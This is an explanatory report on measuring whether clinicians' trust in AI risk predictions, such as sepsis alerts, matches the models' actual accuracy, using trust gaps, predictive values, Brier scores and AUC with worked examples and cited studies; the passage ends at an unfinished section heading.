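# Calibrated trust as a measure of clinicians' reliance on AI risk predictions, and how uneven outcome feedback limits it

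## AI risk predictions, trust and reliance

Trust in an automated system is calibrated when a person's belief about the system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. In medicine, the person is usually a doctor or nurse, and the system is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk, such as the risk of sepsis in the next few hours or readmission within thirty days. Clinicians overtrust a model when they overestimate its accuracy and undertrust it when they underestimate its accuracy. The idea comes from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. It matters in hospitals because patients don't benefit from a good model if staff ignore it and can be harmed if staff follow a poor one.

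Measuring calibrated trust means comparing a clinician's estimate of how often the model is right with how often it was right on held-out cases. These are patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows and whose data the developers kept out of training.

### From a probability to a flag

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient, such as age, vital signs and blood results, to calculate a probability. Staff rarely act on the probability alone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes how a threshold sorts patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, each with a different course of action. Its worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Patients at or above a common threshold of 10% are candidates for the more extensive operation.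 Choosing 10% is a medical judgement about harms, because it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that treats a cancer.

The best-known example on hospital wards is the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen. The score is not an absolute probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*), so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. By Epic's count, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025.

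Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At thresholds chosen this way, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, depending on the site, while 97% to 99% of unflagged patients did not. A nurse who moved from Michigan to the Oregon site would find the same product's flags right twice as often.

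### One thousand patients

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 held-out patients, 100 had the event the model is meant to predict. The model flagged 150 patients, of whom 60 had the event and 90 were false alarms. It missed the other 40 events, and the remaining 810 patients had neither a flag nor an event.

| | Had the event | Did not have the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
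| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four figures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all patients the model sorted correctly: (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87%.
- Sensitivity is the share of events the model flagged: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who had the event: 60 / 150 = 40%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who did not: 810 / 850 = 95.3%.

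Van Calster and colleagues consider positive and negative predictive value (PPV and NPV) more relevant to clinical work than sensitivity, because they describe outcomes among patients the model did or did not flag, and the clinician can see the flag. Sensitivity covers only patients who turned out to have the event, and the clinician does not yet know who they are.

The model's accuracy of 87% is lower than that of a rule that predicts "no event" for everybody. That rule would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%, but would find none of the people who needed help. The model is less accurate because it adds 90 false alarms along with its 60 correct flags. The gap is larger in real sepsis data. Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25, the sepsis model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and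 correctly did not flag 87.6% of the other patients. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 87%, against 96.7% for a rule that never predicts sepsis.

The rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a model in this way, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against judging models by accuracy at all. Accuracy can also mislead clinicians about how much to trust a flag. They can correctly believe that the model is right 87% of the time without realizing that only 40% of its flags are right.

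### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" already had a meaning in this field before anyone applied it to trust. Model calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted risks and observed event rates. Most people take this to mean that if the model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the event. A weaker test only compares the average prediction with the overall event rate.

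ADNEX failed the weaker test when researchers tried it on 894 new patients, who had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. It still ranked patients well. When one woman had a malignant tumour and another had a benign one, it gave the first woman the higher probability about 91% of the time.

The 1,000-patient table does not measure this property. Among the 150 flagged patients, 60 events occurred. A model whose predictions for these patients averaged 40% would have predicted that number correctly, while one whose predictions averaged 70% would have predicted 105 events. The second model greatly overestimates risk, but if both models place the same patients above the threshold, they produce the same four cells and the same 87%.

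Calibrated trust is a property of the clinician's belief about a model. If a model sorts 87% of patients correctly, a clinician who believes that it does has calibrated trust in it, and one who believes it sorts 99% correctly overtrusts it. Calibrated trust also depends on the calibration of the model's probabilities when the screen shows them, because a clinician who takes an inflated 70% at face value overtrusts that number. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses "calibration" for both the model's probabilities and people's trust in the model, and readers of this literature have to check each time which one is meant.

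### Matching trust to capability

The aim of matching trust to a system's capability, rather than simply increasing trust, dates from the 1980s, when human-factors researchers were studying how operators supervise automatic equipment. Bonnie Muir gave an early and influential statement of it in 1987. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) summarizes the idea: trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza et al., 2026) lists Muir's recommendations for calibrating trust, which include helping users decide which tasks to hand over to the machine and correcting the particular parts of their trust that have become miscalibrated.

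*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work cites, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. The review links the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust the automation, for example, but have no time to engage it. The reverse can also happen on a ward: a junior doctor may think little of a sepsis alert and still order the blood tests, because hospital protocol requires them after every alert.

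Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. Lee and See link misuse to overtrust and disuse to distrust, which this report calls undertrust.

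In this scheme, a clinician's estimate of a model's accuracy is a belief, one level below the attitude of trust. Trust in the fuller sense also depends on what people think of how a system works and why it was built, which a measure of perceived accuracy alone leaves out. But such a measure puts a stated probability and an observed frequency on the same scale, and the trust gap is the first minus the second. This subtraction would be hard to do with an answer such as "I mostly trust it".

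Many studies measure only behaviour, not belief. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, such as by counting how often users follow the AI. Researchers cannot infer belief from such a count, because a doctor who acts on 120 of the 150 flags might think that most of them are right, or might think that 40% are right and that missing a case would be much worse than an unneeded test.

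Benk and Sokol also raise a more basic objection. Calibrating trust requires that somebody can establish whether the AI was correct, which is possible only for problems with settled options and knowable answers. The objection has force, but it applies less to risk predictions than to much else that AI now does in medicine. For example, it is possible to check whether a patient met an agreed definition of sepsis within eight hours, but there may be no correct answer to whether a frail patient should go to intensive care at all, and measuring the model's accuracy will not provide one.

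### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. One is calibration, which is how closely the overall level of trust matches the system's capability. In the 1,000-patient example, a clinician who thinks the model sorts 87% of patients correctly is well calibrated in this sense.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the same clinician, asked about each group separately, estimates that the model correctly sorts 88% of unflagged patients and 81% of flagged ones. Weighted by group size, these estimates still average 87%, which matches the model's overall accuracy. But the true figures are 95.3% and 40%. The clinician's trust has poor resolution because it differs by only 7 points between the groups, while the model's accuracy differs by 55.

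With high functional specificity, a person holds separate opinions about separate parts of a system. A clinician might trust the model when it raises no flag but doubt the flags it does raise, or trust it in the emergency department but doubt it on the surgical ward. With low functional specificity, the clinician has one opinion of the whole product. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time, so trust should change when the model's performance changes, for example after a software update or a shift in the mix of patients. A single question about accuracy can test calibration but cannot detect failures of resolution or specificity. In a hospital, those may well be the failures that matter, because staff use the model one patient at a time.

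### The clinician's mental model of accuracy

Most clinicians rely on a mental model of an AI rather than on recall of its held-out test results. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a mental model as a simplified internal picture that people build from experience and use to understand and predict the world. Mental models change with use, but people also filter new information through the ones they already have, and can end up resisting evidence against them. The part that concerns the AI's performance, the mental model of accuracy, consists of a clinician's working beliefs about how often, and for which patients, the AI is right.

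A separate line of research concerns knowing for which patients to trust a model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. In one of their examples, a model that predicts hospital readmission fails for young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has noticed this can overrule the model for those patients and follow it for the others. The pattern is harder to notice when the failures depend on several features, or when the model fails for most such patients but not all. The doctor may also know something missing from the record the model uses, such as that a patient has stopped taking a medicine.

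To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct classification, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for declining the advice, so accepting made sense only when they thought Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. On average, their choices improved with practice, but learning could be slow. One worker, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to distrust the small red ones, then mistakenly trusted it on the blue ones, and made most of the wrong decisions before about round 45. The task was artificial, and the workers were not clinicians. The game also showed them the result of every choice, feedback that clinicians often lack.

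### Why a hospital would measure both

Held-out accuracy measures how well the model sorts patients, but what happens to those patients depends on how staff interpret the flags. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that two systems with identical technical performance can therefore lead to quite different clinical outcomes. Their framework is conceptual and drawn from a literature review, so it gives a reason to investigate the effect but does not measure it. They also propose that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, a failure that alert statistics would miss. In the running example, an unflagged patient's risk is 4.7%, less than half the average of 10%, so some reassurance is justified. But the unflagged group is large, and 40 of the 100 events happen in it.

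Two wards could use this model with the same 87% accuracy but rely on it differently. On the first, staff believe the flags are almost always wrong and dismiss them, so the 60 patients the model correctly flagged do not benefit. On the second, staff respond to every flag and stop watching the other patients. An audit of the model would not detect this difference, but asking staff what they believe would. The hospital could then tell the first ward that two in five flags are right, and the second that about one in twenty unflagged patients will have the event. Correcting these beliefs may not be enough to change what staff do, which is a question for evidence on clinicians' behaviour.

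## Computing the gap between belief and accuracy

The trust gap is a subtraction between two percentages. If b is a clinician's stated confidence, meaning the share of the model's predictions the clinician thinks are correct, and a is the share that were correct on held-out cases, the gap is

g = b − a

In the running example, a is 87%, so a clinician who estimates it at 95% has a trust gap of +8 points, and one who estimates it at 70% has a gap of −17 points.

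Few clinicians will guess the figure exactly, so the researcher also sets a tolerance, τ. Trust is calibrated if the gap lies between −τ and +τ, overtrust if the gap is above that range, and undertrust if it is below. The clinician who says 95% overtrusts the model if τ is 5 points but is calibrated if τ is 10. Because the verdict depends on τ, a study should report the gap as well. τ should be at least as large as the sampling error in a, which is about 2 points either way for 870 correct predictions in 1,000 and about 8 points for 60 correct flags in 150. A much larger τ would hide gaps that change how clinicians treat patients.

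The subtraction also requires b and a to measure the same thing on the same scale. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and system capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that 80 is twice 40. Most trust questionnaires are not ratio scales, so a rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean 80%, although a researcher can easily rescale it and subtract anyway.

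### A signed gap in a working system

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) builds this kind of calculation into a chatbot. At each step, the software estimates the user's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M, both between 0 and 1, and computes Δ = H − M. If Δ exceeds the tolerance, the chatbot displays a warning to check the output. If Δ is below minus the tolerance, it displays a message that the system generally performs well. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 logged steps.

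All fifteen sessions started in undertrust, before participants had interacted with the chatbot. M started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. H started from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. Participants also rated their intention to trust the chatbot at about 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, which suggests little suspicion. Ding and colleagues attribute the initial undertrust to their choice of starting value, and acknowledge that no one has independently shown that the starting values of M and H are comparable.

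Once the sessions were under way, H and M also measured different kinds of things. H depended mainly on whether users accepted the chatbot's answers, which is reliance rather than belief. M depended on a researcher's judgement of each event, entered by hand before the user had seen the reply. In one legal session, the researcher introduced a fault that lowered M from 0.730 to 0.492, and the gap rose to +0.384. One step later, after the user had rated the faulty answer, H fell and the gap shrank to +0.158. Much of the recorded overtrust therefore came from the delay between the fault and the user's rating. A hospital could make the same mistake if it compared the measured accuracy of a new model version with beliefs that staff had formed about the old one.

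The tolerances were also a problem. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one, 0.06, for legal tasks, which they judged riskiest, and looser ones of 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks. The legal sessions still had the lowest share of steps outside the tolerance, 64% against 82% in the financial sessions, because their gaps were smaller. Across all three types of task, the typical gap was 0.148 in either direction, about twice the tolerance.

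A shrinking gap can also have more than one cause. When a researcher prompted the chatbot to correct an answer during a spell of overtrust, the gap narrowed all six times because M rose, even though the user's trust also rose three of those times. The gap alone doesn't show whether users became better informed or the system improved, so b and a need to be recorded separately. The two are easier to compare for a clinical risk model, because the clinician estimates the percentage of flags that are correct, which is what the model's PPV measures.

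### How gaps cancel

An overall gap of zero can hide poor resolution. Suppose a clinician believes that 80% of flags are right and that 88.2% of non-flags are right, a non-flag being the model's implied prediction that an unflagged patient will not have the event. The model flags 15% of patients, so the clinician's overall belief is

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 88.2% = 87%

This equals the model's measured accuracy, so the trust gap is zero. But the true accuracy is 40% for flags and 95.3% for non-flags, so the clinician overtrusts flags by 40 percentage points and undertrusts non-flags by 7.

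The clinician expects 120 of the 150 flags to be right, but only 60 are, and expects 750 of the 850 non-flags to be right, but 810 are. These errors of 60 patients in opposite directions cancel in the total number of correct predictions, but not in their effect on care. The clinician puts the risk of the event at 80% instead of 40% for a flagged patient, and at nearly 12% instead of 4.7% for an unflagged one. Together, these beliefs imply 220 events among the 1,000 patients, when there were 100. Someone who acted on them would treat too many people in both groups.

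Separate gaps reveal the problem. For each group k, the researcher computes

g_k = b_k − a_k

where a_k is the PPV for flagged patients and the NPV for unflagged ones. If w_k is the group's share of all patients, and the clinician's overall belief is the weighted average of the group beliefs, then the overall gap is the weighted sum of the group gaps:

g = Σ w_k g_k

Positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum. Taking absolute values first prevents that and gives the mean absolute gap:

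Σ w_k |g_k| = 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 7.06 = 12 points

The mean absolute gap does not show whether a clinician overtrusts or undertrusts the AI. A gap of 12 points could belong to a clinician who overtrusts it in every group, one who undertrusts it in every group, or the one in the example, and each needs different advice. The signed group gaps are more useful for deciding what to tell staff, while the mean absolute gap is convenient for comparing wards or following one ward over time.

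Overtrust and undertrust can also cancel out within each group. Suppose 100 flagged patients have moderately high predicted risks and 50 have very high ones, and 30 patients in each set have the event. A clinician who believes every flag has a 40% chance of being right has no gap for flags as a whole, but overtrusts the moderate flags by 10 points and undertrusts the very high ones by 20. Dividing patients into risk bands reveals these gaps. However, each further division leaves fewer patients per band and requires another estimate from the clinician, so a handful of bands is probably the practical limit.

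Averaging over clinicians can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model is 87% accurate, but one doctor thinks it is 97% accurate and another thinks it is 77% accurate. Their average belief is 87%, so the department would appear perfectly calibrated even though each doctor is off by 10 percentage points. Researchers should compute the size of the gap for each clinician before averaging.

### Scoring each prediction

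A more detailed method asks for stated confidence in every prediction and compares each answer with what happened. Let b_i be the clinician's stated confidence that prediction i is correct, and let c_i be 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference:

(1/N) Σ (b_i − c_i)²

This is a Brier score, first proposed for weather forecasts and applied here to a clinician's confidence in a model. A score of zero is perfect. Being 90% confident in a prediction adds 0.01 to the sum if the prediction is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong.

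When a clinician gives the same answer for every patient in a group, the score splits into two parts:

Σ w_k (b_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k (1 − a_k)

The first part is the squared group gaps, which come to 0.028 for the clinician who believes 80% and 88.2%. The second part is 0.074 whatever the clinician believes, because even someone who knows that exactly 40% of flags are right cannot tell from the flag alone which ones they are. Scoring below 0.074 requires knowing more about individual patients, for instance that a high risk score reflects a lab error or that a patient's chronic illness always sets off the alert.

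Researchers often group answers by the confidence people stated instead of by the model's output. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions were correct. They sorted the responses into bands of stated confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This measure, the expected calibration error, is calculated like the mean absolute gap but uses different groups, so the two can differ for the same answers. If a clinician says 87% for every patient, all 1,000 predictions fall into one band. Because 87% of them are correct, the expected calibration error is zero. Grouping the same answers by flag gives a mean absolute gap of 14 points.

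A cruder case-by-case method treats trust as yes or no. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts the highest of three ranks of reliance as trust and the other two as a lack of trust. By this measure, physicians trusted a wrong answer from an agentic AI system in 49 cases and did not trust a correct one in 5. These counts show which error is more common, but they measure reliance rather than belief and do not distinguish a physician who barely preferred an answer from one who was certain of it.

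### Calibration and discrimination

The clinician who says 87% every time is right about the model's average accuracy but cannot tell which predictions are wrong. Researchers call the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones discrimination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points out that an AI system's own confidence can be well calibrated on average even if it is the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

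The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction received a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the measures for four clinicians who judged the same model and each had an overall belief of 87%.

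| Belief about flags | Belief about non-flags | Overall trust gap | Mean absolute gap, by flag | Brier-type score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 87% | 0 | 14.1 points | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 88.2% | 0 | 12.0 points | 0.102 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 95.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 0 | 15.0 points | 0.118 | 0.19 |

The clinician who believes that 80% of flags are right discriminates as well as the one who knows the true figure is 40%, because both trust flags less than non-flags and AUC depends only on that order. The clinician in the last row understandably assumes that an alarm is probably right, and so trusts flags more than non-flags. For a rare event that order is backwards, and the AUC falls well below chance.

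A small average gap can also hide large calibration errors in real data. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports several of these measures for 554 placement decisions by the language model GPT-4.1, of which 296 were correct. Here the belief is the model's confidence in its own decisions rather than a clinician's trust in an AI, but the calculation is the same. The model's elicited belief exceeded its accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, yet its expected calibration error was 15.2 points and its Brier score was 0.253. Always answering 53.4%, the overall accuracy, would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.249.

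The same model's raw probabilities were 43.8 points too high. Rescaling them removed almost all of the excess, but AUC stayed about the same (0.644 before and 0.623 after). Similarly, a hospital training session that persuades staff to take ten points off every estimate may close the trust gap without helping them spot wrong flags.

Calibration can improve without a matching improvement in discrimination, the ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that newer AI agents estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones, but on GAIA, one of its two benchmarks, their ability to predict which tasks they would fail had largely stagnated or declined. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence was well calibrated but discriminated weakly, with an AUC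 of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. A clinician who ignored every prediction that felt doubtful would face the same kind of trade-off between avoiding errors and losing correct predictions.

Users' ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect predictions can make even a poor model useful. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. If an explanation revealed the model's error boundary, users could still rely on it for the cases it handles well. On their account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to whatever distinguishes its correct cases from its incorrect ones, which a good overall score does not provide.

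### The clinician's sensitivity and the model's

When people judge their own answers, psychologists call this kind of discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. It is the degree to which someone's confidence is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) contrast it with metacognitive bias, a general tendency to be over- or underconfident. The trust gap resembles metacognitive bias, and the AUC in the table resembles metacognitive sensitivity.

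Researchers use "sensitivity" for two different measures that matter when a clinician uses a model. The model's own sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its correct predictions from its errors. The clinician's sensitivity to the model's errors is how well the clinician's confidence in the model separates those same correct predictions and errors. The clinician's confidence in their own diagnosis is a separate matter. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, warn that the AUC developers usually publish measures how well a model separates positive from negative cases, such as patients with and without the event, which is different from both sensitivities. The 91% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, is an AUC of this usual kind.

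A risk model with a 10% threshold will flag a patient whose estimated risk of malignancy is 12%, although by the model's own estimate the flag has only a 12% chance of being correct. If the estimated risk is 4%, the model won't flag the patient, and the absence of a flag has a 96% chance of being correct. A clinician who takes a flag to mean that malignancy is more likely than not will misunderstand the model's risk estimate, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

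Li and Steyvers tested whether people benefit from a model's sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 110 participants moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Each participant answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Four of the five AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in sensitivity. Among these four, participants' final accuracy was 67% with the AI whose confidence carried no information (AUC 0.50) and 78% with the one whose confidence was almost perfectly sensitive (AUC 0.99). The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but also had an AUC of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%.

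So a less accurate AI can be the better adviser if people can tell when it is likely to be wrong and have some knowledge of their own to use instead. In the theory that Li and Steyvers develop alongside the experiment, a person who is only guessing does best by always following the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters. The experiment's participants also had ample opportunity to learn how reliable the AI's confidence was, because they saw the correct answer after every one of 100 trials.

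A model's confidence can separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than its users can. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, language models' internal confidence did this with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read only the models' ordinary explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities. A hospital that displays a flag but hides the predicted risk may lose information in much the same way.

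Lee and colleagues want AI systems to report their long-run sensitivity, so that users know how much to rely on a confidence score. One candidate measure is the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by d′, a measure of how well the answers themselves separate signal from noise. The optimal value is 1. The proposal is reasonable but untested, and it covers only the model's confidence in its own answers. The ratio is harder to apply to a clinician judging a model, because the model gives the answers while the clinician supplies the confidence and may have information the model lacks. The clinician's ratio could therefore in principle exceed 1. For measuring the clinician's confidence, AUC is easier to interpret.

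### When the match is an accident

All these measures compare numbers, which can match by luck. A doctor who assumes that any hospital software is right about 87% of the time has a trust gap of zero for the model in the example, without learning anything about it. Jacovi and colleagues would call this trust unwarranted. They count trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's capability would change the trust. Benk and Sokol trace this causal interpretation to research on trust in automation, where "calibrated", "appropriate" and "warranted" mean the same thing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes between the terms, with warranted trust expected to be mostly appropriate but appropriate trust not always warranted.

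Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right. But the user would still trust a worse model behind the same interface. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar influence in longer explanations, which made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

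Whether a clinician's belief about the model's accuracy is well founded or only accidentally correct probably doesn't matter for current patients, since an estimate of 87% leads to the same decisions either way. It matters when the model's performance changes, because a belief that never depended on that performance won't necessarily change with it. A single measurement of zero gap can't show whether the belief depends on the model's performance.

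The objection does suggest its own remedy, which Jacovi and colleagues set out as a three-step test. Measure trust, change the model's actual trustworthiness by impairing or improving it, and measure trust again. Asking for stated confidence at both points, instead of recording reliance, keeps the test on belief, and the result fits in a ratio:

r = (b₂ − b₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

Suppose researchers replace the 87% model with one that is 70% accurate. The doctor who trusts all software equally still says 87%, so r is 0 and the trust gap is now +17 points. Another doctor says 97% before the change and 80% after it. For this doctor, r is 1 because the estimate fell by the same 17 points as the model's accuracy, but it was 10 points too high both times. Warranted trust and calibrated trust are therefore separate findings, and a study needs both b − a and r. It also needs a comparison group whose model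 stays the same, since estimates may change with practice alone.

Experiments that varied a system's performance have had mixed results. Yu and colleagues (2019) manipulated the accuracy of a simple decision support system and found that users' trust came to approximate its accuracy after repeated interactions. Trust rose for systems that were more than 70% accurate and fell for less accurate ones. In the chatbot sessions of Ding and colleagues, the estimate of users' trust did not change after 16 of 25 deliberate or observed drops in performance. But the estimate was coarse, and the screen displayed the trust scores throughout, which may have influenced the ratings.

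Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed each of 418 British lay people one of five sets of AI predictions about skin lesions, with the AI's accuracy varying between sets. Average ratings came close to the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen, but Ventura and colleagues caution that the match may be no better than chance. The set people saw explained about 7% of the variation in their accuracy estimates, but a third of the variation in the gap between those estimates and the performance benchmarks. Ventura and colleagues take the larger share as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. It could equally arise if the estimates stayed the same while the benchmarks changed, in which case the correlation (r) between them would be near zero.

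The test also depends on what clinicians can find out between the two measurements. A doctor who read the validation report and repeats its figure of 87% has warranted trust in one sense, because the report would have given a lower figure for a worse model. Jacovi and colleagues accept sound evaluation as a proper source of trust. But if the model later deteriorates, this doctor will keep saying 87% until a new report or experience with patients corrects the figure.

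Researchers can test whether nurses notice a change in a sepsis model's accuracy by using past cases with known outcomes or changes that happen anyway, since no hospital could secretly impair the model on a live ward. When a hospital raises its alert threshold, for example, the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) usually rises, and staff can estimate that share before the change and some months after it. Researchers can also compare hospitals. If nurses at the sites where Wong and colleagues found the lowest and highest PPV gave the same estimate, at least one group would be wrong, and if the other group were right, that would look like luck.

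## Asking clinicians how accurate they think the model is

To calculate a trust gap, a researcher needs the clinician's estimate of the model's accuracy as a percentage. Many studies of trust in AI don't collect this estimate. Researchers use four kinds of questions to measure trust, and they can get the estimate only from those about the model's overall accuracy or about a single prediction.

| Subject of the question | Example | Valid comparison |
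|---|---|---|
| General attitude to the system | "I can trust this system", rated from 1 to 7 | Other ratings on the same scale |
| The model's overall accuracy | "Out of 100 predictions, how many are correct?" | The model's accuracy on held-out cases |
| One prediction | "How likely is it that this flag is correct?" | Whether the prediction was correct, over many cases |
| The clinician's own decision | "How sure are you of your diagnosis?" | The clinician's own accuracy |

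### Attitude scales

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) uses a short attitude scale on which people rate three statements from 1 to 7: that they could trust the AI tool, that they were confident in it and that it was reliable. The longer Trust in Automation Scale, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapts to AI explanations, also covers how familiar people are with an explanation and whether it could have negative consequences. A nurse could reasonably think that a sepsis alert is 87% accurate and also that it has negative consequences. Such scales fit Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but their total scores combine beliefs about accuracy with other responses.

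Researchers can rescale any score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability. Ventura and colleagues did this with the Trust in AI Scale, a questionnaire of 30 statements rated from 1 to 5. They set the lowest possible score to 0 and the highest to 1, so an average of about 3.9 became 0.73. Dividing by five would have given 0.78 and changed the trust gap by 5 points, and people's answers give no reason to prefer either method.

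In the running example, the model is 87% accurate. A clinician who chooses 4 out of 5 for every statement would score 0.75 and appear to undertrust the model by 12 percentage points, even though they never estimated its accuracy. One who chooses the midpoint every time would appear to believe that the model is right half the time.

A finer scale doesn't solve the problem. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people rated their human adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 might mean "better than most advisers" rather than "right 80% of the time".

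Ratings show which AI estimates clinicians trust more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* had 20 radiology residents rate their confidence in AI risk estimates for invented breast-imaging cases. The median rating was 4 when the AI's estimate was concordant with the case and 2 when it was discordant. A 4 could mean 70% or 95%, so the ratings can't be used to calculate a trust gap. But they could be used to calculate an AUC for how well residents tell good estimates from bad ones, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

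### Estimates of the AI's accuracy

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asked 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to estimate the accuracy of AI-generated diagnosis lists, from 0% to 100%, after reading 20 written cases. Each case came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet before they see a doctor. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians had also said, for each case, whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis.

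These ten physicians said yes in 151 of their 200 judgements, or 75.5%. Sakamoto and colleagues report that the physicians' overall estimate of the model's accuracy was similar, at 72.5%. Both figures are well above the true 50%. The agreement between them gives some support for using a single question, although the physicians may have remembered how often they had said yes.

Unlike the overall estimate, the case-by-case answers also show whether the physicians could tell good lists from bad ones. They said yes to 87 of the 100 lists that included the correct diagnosis and to 64 of the 100 that didn't, so they could tell them apart a little but still accepted most of the bad lists.

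Yes-or-no answers also don't show how sure a physician is. A physician who is 60% sure of every list would say yes every time and appear to believe that the AI was always right. Asking for a probability in each case avoids this.

If the screen shows a 12% risk of sepsis, "Is this prediction correct?" has no clear answer, because one patient's outcome can't confirm or refute a 12% risk. The researcher can instead ask how likely it is that the flag is correct, or how many of 100 patients with the same score would develop sepsis. If the clinician has examined the patient, only the second question is about the model alone, because the answer to the first also includes what the clinician saw at the bedside.

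### Whether people distinguish the questions

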